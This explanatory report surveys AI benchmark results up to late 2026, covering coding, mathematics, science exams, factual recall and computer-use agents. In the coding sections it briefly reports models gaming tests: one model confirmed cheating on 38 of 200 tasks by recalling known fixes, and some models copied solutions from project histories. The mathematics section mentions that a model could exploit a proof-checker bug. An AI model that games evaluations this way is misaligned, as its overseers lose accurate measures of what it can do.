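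Pro had the same kinds of defects as Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review with final human judgements counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some defects raise scores because weak tests let incomplete work pass, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. A model that fails just 7% of such a benchmark has probably passed many tests it could not have passed from the written instructions alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models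 copied solutions from project histories.

SWE-bench Pro also has a private part, with 276 tasks from companies' unpublished code, which models are very unlikely to have seen in training. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* compares the two parts using Scale AI's runs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on public code and 23.4% on private code. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 51.9% and 47.1%, a 4.8-point gap that is within the sampling error for 276 tasks.

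On private code, the score doubled between two models released about ten weeks apart, while the public score rose by only six points. Leakage could explain why Opus 4.5 did so much better on public code, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap nearly vanished in the next version. A fault in the earlier private run would explain the figures equally well. The Opus 4.6 result is more useful by itself, since it shows that a model could handle nearly half of a set of substantial tasks in code it had not seen. It doesn't show how close Fable 5.2 would come to its 93% on the same test.

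DeepSWE provides another check because it uses new problems written for real projects instead of old repairs, so there is no published solution to remember. Its solutions are also about 5.5 times as long as those in Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The DeepSWE scores below for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from the same paper. The later DeepSWE scores come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra and use version 1.1 of the test. The Verified scores are from Vals AI, and the Pro scores are the developers' own, collected by LLM Reference and R&D World (2026).

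| Model | Verified (published repairs) | Pro (published repairs) | DeepSWE (new problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 58.6% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 | 96.2% | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 79.2% | 73.7% |

Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by more than ten points on Pro but lost to it by 12 on DeepSWE. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 by nearly 15 points on Pro but by only one on DeepSWE. Claude models are strong at coding, but their large lead on Pro may be partly due to memorized repairs or Anthropic's harness. The table also contains evidence of real improvement, since Anthropic's DeepSWE score rose by almost 16 points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, more than its Pro score did, although the change of version makes the exact size of the gain uncertain. OpenAI's scores barely changed on the new problems but rose by nearly 14 points on Verified.

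Endor Labs, a software security company, tries to detect memorised answers in its own coding test. Its *Claude Fable 5* reports confirmed cheating by that model on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by recalling a known fix. No instruction in the prompt could prevent this. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, found no confirmed cheating by GPT-6 Astra, which produced working code on 82.1% of the tasks, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain is genuine unless the detector missed a great deal of cheating.

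### Rebuilding a program without its source

Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode in June 2026 to find out how large a project a model can finish alone. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input and see the output, and it has the documentation and some sample tests. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and software for biologists.

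A rebuilt program must print exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of test cases, and a single mismatch counts as failure. Because the tests compare only output, a model can use any code structure and function names, which avoids the main defect of SWE-bench. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a model can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch AI also moves the finished code to a separate environment without the original program, so a model can't submit the original in place of its own work.

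Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks, but did not time an attempt. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure way of handling dates, so they do not count as solutions under the benchmark's rule.

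Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best overall score of 56% on 8 July. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* attributes this score to Opus 4.7 and adds that every model still failed the most complex programs. Clark (2026) reports the benchmark makers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Epoch's public leaderboard uses a different selection of programs and different limits from the original paper, so its scores are not directly comparable with the paper's.

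Contamination remains possible, since the original programs are open source and models have probably been trained on many of them. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it did not determine which programs the models could rebuild.

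### The speed of each climb

The record on Verified passed 80% within 18 months of the benchmark's release. On Pro, which has larger tasks, this took about nine months, although the change of harness makes the climb look faster than it was. The speed of these gains is more informative than the low starting scores, and no single flaw can explain it, because progress has been rapid on tests with different weaknesses. New contest problems avoid the risk that old repairs have leaked into training data. SWE-bench's hidden tests may require a particular function name, while MirrorCode's scores depend only on what the program does.

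These tests all rely on automatic checks of behaviour, which miss much of what programmers value. Senior SWE-Bench, a newer benchmark, also judges whether a solution is well designed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the benchmark's tasks under the basic rule and 15.9% when design also counted. Fable 5 led on the stricter measure, with 29.1%.

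## Mathematics and science exam benchmarks

In mathematics, as in coding, researchers have repeatedly replaced benchmarks with harder ones. In 2021 they tested models on problems for schoolchildren. By the end of 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in the subject. Science exams have a shorter record, and models had nearly solved the main one by the end of 2025.

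### From school problems to olympiad gold

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 primary-school word problems. In one, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must give the total, 72. GPT-4 solved 92% of the test problems in March 2023. The 42% error rate that Stanford HAI gives for GSM8K is probably the share of flagged questions that were invalid. Its chart labels the figure as precision among 50 questions, and no model could score 92% if 42% of all the questions were bad.

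MATH, released in 2021, has 12,500 problems from American school contests. The best model scored 6.9% at first, and OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The effect of reasoning was even clearer on AIME, a 15-question exam whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 questions on average and o1 solved 74%.

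The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs, which human judges mark. Google DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024 with specialised systems. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The model that scored 35 points in 2025 read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit. The seven-point gain understates the advance because the score doesn't reflect this change in method.

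The gold medal itself was less surprising. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the same line of models had already solved a "medium-hard" problem from the 2025 US olympiad, rated 30 on an informal difficulty scale. The problems that models solved at the international contest were rated between 5 and 25. Because the contest has only six problems a year, the score depends heavily on how many happen to be easy enough for the models to solve.

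### How programs grade mathematics

AIME is easy to grade because a program only has to compare two whole numbers. FrontierMath extends automatic grading to research-level problems, so no mathematician has to read the working. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can run Python code while it works, and then submits a short function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The function must finish within 30 seconds, and the model gets one point or none.

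When a contest grades only the final answer, a lucky guess earns as much as a proof. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay that discusses OpenAI's o3-mini, argues that contests with whole-number answers require quite different skills from proof contests or a mathematician's job. In its author's experience, the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone with enough practice.

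Formal proof checking removes the guessing. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A very small example is:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) :=
  ha.add hb
```

The first line states that if *a* and *b* are even, so is their sum. The second line is the proof, which applies a result from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. If the proof had a gap, Lean would reject it.

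A small core program, the kernel, makes that decision. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends also running several independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. This precaution became more important in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs. In principle, a model could exploit a bug in a checker instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen any do so unless asked.

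Grading by final answer requires a known answer, but a proof checker can also grade attempts at unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark that uses a proof checker to grade attempts at 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. People still have to check that each formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but only once per problem.

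### FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The best of the first models that Epoch AI tested solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Scientific American. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the record jumped to 24% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, and reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. The 24% score probably overstates the ability of the model that customers could use, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 10% in Epoch's own test.

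Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the top score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of that year, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. OpenAI lists a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

Part of the rise in 2026 may come from repairs to the test. In June, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so earlier and later scores are not directly comparable. But the repairs can't explain the whole gain. Even if no model could have scored on any of the faulty problems, the 2025 score of 40.7% would equal about 70% on the sound ones, and a rise from 70% to 94% would still cut wrong answers by four fifths.

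Errors in the problems may explain why the benchmark once seemed to have a ceiling. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems, almost exactly the share that Epoch later found free of errors. The match could be a coincidence, because a problem with a minor error may still be solvable.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's scores, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the hardest tier.

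Comparing AI models with people on FrontierMath is difficult because few mathematicians know all the fields it covers. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of strong students and subject experts had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer questions than the teams solved between them. The time limit favoured the model, since a specialist can need most of that time for a single typical problem.

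### Famous open problems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and a correct proof carries a $1 million prize.

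Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

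The amount of human help varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore the joint work of an expert and a model, and the October results are better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance.

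These results also weaken the worry about short answers. Models were solving major open problems within months of doing well on FrontierMath. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

David Rein and colleagues at New York University published GPQA, a set of four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. People with doctorates, or studying for them, wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field then tried each one. Skilled people from other fields also tried them, with free use of the web, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the experts generally got right and most of the people from other fields got wrong.

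The 81.2% expert baseline is probably too high, because the same experts' answers helped decide which questions stayed in the set. In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates, who scored 69.7%. o1 had already passed that lower score before o3 reached 87.7%.

Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, only ten points better than guessing. The record reached 93% by the end of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% in September 2026, missing about eight questions. OpenAI's launch table lists five other models between 92.6% and 95.3%, so the test is now a poor guide to which is best. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that new reasoning tests must lack at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and an advantage for human experts over AI.

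Humanity's Last Exam left more room for improvement. By the end of 2025, the record score had risen from 8.3% to 38.3% in about a year. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, both with tools. Tools such as web search help with questions that need only memory, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

### The effect of reasoning models

Epoch AI's database has scores from its own tests before and after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The table gives the best score at each date.

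| Date | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 35% (Claude 2) | No score |
| June 2024 | 54% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| December 2024 | 77% (o1) | 9% (o1) |
| August 2025 | 87% (Grok 4, released in July) | 25% (GPT-5) |

The record score on GPQA rose by 19 percentage points in the 11 months before June 2024, by 23 in the next six months, and by ten in the seven months after that. Odds give a fairer comparison than points. Adjusted for the 25% that guessing yields on a four-choice test, the odds are (*s* − 0.25)/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score. These odds doubled about every 5.6 months in the first period, every 3.2 months in the second, and every 6.2 months in the third.

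Reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores on science questions, after which progress returned to roughly its old pace. The first doubling time is the least certain because Claude 2 scored so close to chance. If its true score were 37%, that doubling time would be 6.5 months, and the pattern would still hold.

FrontierMath shows a more lasting change. Scores before o1 were too close to zero to show a trend. The odds of a correct answer then doubled every 4.4 months, from o1's score of 9% to 40.7% at the end of 2025. In 2026 they doubled about every three months, even assuming the benchmark repairs had the largest effect considered above.

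AI progress in mathematics did not clearly outpace progress in other academic subjects until 2026. During 2025, the odds of a correct answer rose about sevenfold on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. By September 2026, they had risen at least another 6.7-fold on FrontierMath but only threefold on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools. This comparison is rough because many of the exam's questions are mathematical and faulty answer keys may be lowering its scores.

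### Choosing problems and understanding the answers

None of these benchmarks requires a model to decide which problem is worth solving. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and one of them, Thomas Bloom, selected the 68 Erdős problems. The graders give no credit for a clear explanation.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader objection in September 2026. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but calls solving them only a proxy for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they had usually found new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of "true/false" verdicts will damage this process.

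The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates their concern. Torres reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The checkers established that the hypothesis is true without giving mathematicians a readable account of why.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen replied that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians may learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the people who wrote the classification could explain their own parts of it.

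Mathematicians are nevertheless using the models. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of that increase may reflect researchers being more open about using AI, but 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

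## Factual recall and its dependence on pretraining

People can work out the answers to some questions but must already know the answers to others. For example, they can work out the last digit of 7^2014. Powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1 in a repeating cycle, and 2014 is two more than a multiple of four, so the answer is 9. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives 2014 as the year in which the University of Science and Technology of China first held Hackergame, its hacking contest. Nobody could derive that year from other facts, so a model without internet access can only give it if it learned it in training or guesses correctly. Science exams such as GPQA Diamond mix the two kinds of question.

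### Room for a fact

Recall should depend on the scale of pretraining because a fact must appear often enough in the training data for a model to learn it, and the model must have enough capacity to store it.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested how factual recall in models of that period depended on their pretraining data. For each question, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the effect was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

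A model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In experiments with artificial sets of facts, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models could store at most two bits of knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Identifying the year a contest started from about 500 possible years takes nine bits (2^9 = 512), or at least four or five parameters. By the paper's estimate, seven billion parameters at two bits each could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Li cites a later figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

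Real models store far fewer facts than this limit suggests, because they also need parameters for grammar and reasoning, and many facts appear only a few times in their training data. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Size matters more than release date

Li tested the link between model size and factual recall with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Across 93 models with published sizes of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Some of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce. Their scores tracked total parameters more closely than parameters in use,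 as one would expect if recall depends on storage rather than computation.

Newer models were hardly better at factual recall than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li cites research finding that the number of parameters needed for a given score on general benchmarks has halved about every 3.5 months. If recall had followed the same trend, accuracy would have risen by 1.3 points a month.

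Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped any question that a larger model missed and a smaller one got right. This selection favours a strong link with size, so the 16-point figure may be somewhat too high. But it doesn't obviously explain why two and a half years of better training methods made so little difference.

### Recall compared with mathematics

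Early scores on MMLU also rose with scale. The benchmark was released in 2020 and has four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, no better than guessing, but the version with 175 billion scored 44%. The amount of training data mattered too. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored about 67%, compared with 60% for the company's earlier Gopher model, which was four times as large but had trained on less than a quarter as much text. GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023, and by the end of 2024 the best models were above 90%.

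MMLU is an imperfect test of recall because some questions require calculation and a model only has to recognise the right option. This may explain Li's observation that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in October 2024, consists of more than 4,000 short factual questions with no answer options. It separates recall from reasoning much more clearly than multiple-choice questions do. The table compares OpenAI's published SimpleQA scores with its scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam.

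| Model | Type | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General model without long reasoning | 12% | 38% |
| o1-mini | Small reasoning model | 70% | 8% |
| o1 | Larger reasoning model | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest model at its release, without long reasoning | 37% | 62.5% |

The small reasoning model o1-mini nearly matched o1 in mathematics but answered far fewer factual questions correctly than GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI specialised it in science and mathematics. In the fairer comparison between GPT-4o and o1, the odds of a correct answer were about 21 times higher for o1 on AIME, but only 1.4 times higher on SimpleQA. GPT-4.5, which relied on more pretraining instead of long reasoning, beat o1 on factual recall but got half o1's score in mathematics.

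Li's results show a similar split in 2025. GPT-4.1, which does not use long reasoning, scored 77.2% on Li's questions, while the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 scored 76.9% and 76.5%. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 10% in Epoch AI's tests and GPT-5 scored 25%. Recall improved again with GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6% on Li's questions. Li interprets this as the result of a larger model, although OpenAI does not publish its models' sizes.

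The AA-Omniscience benchmark gives a longer record of the best scores. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and another for a 2020 Privy Council case on contract law. Models answer without search or other tools.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, 39%, in November 2025. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67%, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark. The odds of a correct answer therefore tripled in ten months, doubling about every six months. On FrontierMath, the odds doubled about every three months in 2026.

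Even the six-month figure may overstate how fast recall has improved, because Jackson and colleagues screened the questions against leading models, the same method used for Humanity's Last Exam. More than half of the 28-point gain also came from a single early jump, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 56%. In the spring, Artificial Analysis still listed GPT-5.5's 57% as the record. From Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.1, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.6.

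In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model on the new set, with 68%.

### Knowing and guessing

AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident. Its accuracy score is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

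Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and guesses correctly on one in ten of the others. Its developer then trains it to abstain on 40 of the 50 questions it doesn't know.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 100% | 10 |
| Usually abstains | 51 | 9 | 40 | 51% | 18% | 42 |

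The second version has no more factual knowledge than the first, and its accuracy is slightly lower because it gets fewer answers right by guessing. But its net score is four times as high, and it is much better for someone who can't check the answers.

Google's models changed in a similar way in early 2026. Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 points lower. Its net score was 17 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and recalled slightly more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher.

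Hallucination rates still differed widely among leading models in autumn 2026. Published rates included 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, although the same arithmetic puts its accuracy at only about 59%.

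Net scores can also favor a model that answers no questions correctly. At the benchmark's launch, a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 37, because only three of the 36 tested models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its general index of ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

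Accuracy is the better guide to what a model knows, but it can underrate models that often refuse to answer. On Li's questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% without extended reasoning and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals, which count as wrong answers. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the newer model has lost knowledge.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

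Reasoning does more than help models derive answers, because it also improves their accuracy on simple factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off, using SimpleQA and a second set of factual questions. All three gave more correct answers with reasoning. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions that a model got right at least once.

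Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Very long filler helped less, and no length of filler matched real reasoning.

The content of the reasoning matters too. Models often listed related facts before answering. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, most of the benefit remained. But a false fact in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

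Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model has never stored from those it has stored but fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the text leading up to each one. If a model could supply the missing fact, they counted it as stored. To count it as recalled, they required the model to answer four questions correctly without that text, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

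GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall roughly 30% of all the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning thus improved the odds of success about threefold, which is substantial but far below the 21-fold difference between GPT-4o and o1 on AIME.

Recall was also the main obstacle for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. The 2022 forecast about rare facts therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia.

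These findings weaken but don't overturn the claim that better recall requires more pretraining. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they did not seem to have stored. Some of the facts recovered from the second group may have been inferences, or stored facts that the test missed. Storage also depended on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

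Across Li's 30 pairs of models with reasoning on and off, reasoning added an average of 2.3 points, with effects ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Some of the losses probably came from more refusals. Reasoning helped most on moderately obscure facts and not at all on the rarest. Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, whereas Li's hardest questions include researchers whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. A model may have stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts but very few of the facts needed for Li's hardest questions.

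Search tools avoid much of the problem. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieving documents made accuracy less dependent on how often a fact appeared in pretraining. But a model needs some knowledge to search well. The benchmark's launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the abbreviation stands for Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

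## Web, computer-use and office-work agents

Much office work consists of moving information between websites, forms and desktop programs. METR estimated in 2025 that AI was about two years further behind at this work than at software. Agents have since passed the human baseline on the best-known computer-use test, but they still fail most long assignments.

### How a test runs

OSWorld, released in April 2024, has 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with ordinary programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. The model receives an instruction and a screenshot, then chooses an action. The harness carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps.

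Suppose the instruction is to add up twelve monthly sales figures and save the file. In simplified form, a successful run could be:

```python
click(412, 618)            # the empty cell below the figures
type_text("=SUM(B2:B13)")
press("enter")
press("ctrl+s")
```

The numbers in the first line are a position on the screen. Afterwards, a script opens the saved file and checks that the cell contains the right total. The script doesn't check how the total got there, so a model that edited the file with a short program would also pass.

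A check of the final state can reject correct work, as the hidden tests in SWE-bench can. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the checker had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. If OSWorld's checker rejected valid results in the same share of failed runs, an agent that scored 66% would have lost nearly four points. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how many passes were undeserved.

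### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *pⁿ*. For a 50-step task, raising *p* from 98% to 99.5% raises the success rate from about 36% to about 78%.

According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, OSWorld tasks take about 30 tool calls on average, while those in its 2026 successor, OSWorld 2.0, take about 318.

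| Success per step | 30 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 78% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 95% | 73% |

A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a very low score into a respectable one, which may partly explain why agent scores stay low for a long time and then climb quickly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but real agents do recover. If an agent noticed and undid half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and it would complete 61% of 50-step tasks instead of 36%.

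Results from τ-bench, a 2024 test from the software company Sierra, suggest that errors aren't independent either. The model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows written rules and changes orders or bookings, and a script then compares the database with the correct one. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸). The real figure was somewhat under 25%, because the failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Such an agent does better on long tasks than the formula predicts from its average error rate, but retrying helps less on the tasks it fails.

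Agents can also succeed more often by taking fewer steps. Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test of office work, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. If each turn had a 98% chance of success, that difference alone would raise the success rate for the whole task from 30% to 62%.

### Scores since 2023

WebArena, from 2023, uses working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check.

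| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14% (GPT-4, 2023) | Over 60% (2025) | 78% |
| OSWorld | 12% (April 2024) | 90.2% (August 2026) | 72% |
| τ-bench | Under 50% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% on its successor, τ²-bench (spring 2026) | None |
| BrowseComp | 1.9% (GPT-4o with browsing, 2025) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | About 25% within two hours |
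| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% (July 2026) | 32.0% (Muse Spark 1.3, 2026) | None |

OSWorld has the most detailed score history. OpenAI's first computer-use agent scored 38.1% in January 2025, and by the end of that year the best score was 66.3%, about six points below the human score. An agent from a company in Hangzhou later scored 90.2% (赵, 2026, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*). It also ranked first among agent frameworks, so its harness accounts for some of that score. The odds of success on OSWorld doubled about every four and a half months from April 2024 to August 2026. The odds on FrontierMath doubled at close to that rate during 2025, and faster in 2026, at every three months.

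XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a revised version of OSWorld in July 2025, and gentic.news reports that it includes more than 300 bug fixes. Some of the later gains may therefore come from these fixes. The human baseline comes from students who took the original version and did not know the programs well, so an experienced office worker would probably score higher.

The τ²-bench figure appears in a newsletter by Doroshenko, where it ranked only second out of 381. BrowseComp is also close to saturation, since OpenAI lists four models scoring between 87.4% and 91.5%. People did poorly on it because they gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours of searching. Beating them therefore shows a model's persistence and speed more than better judgement about sources.

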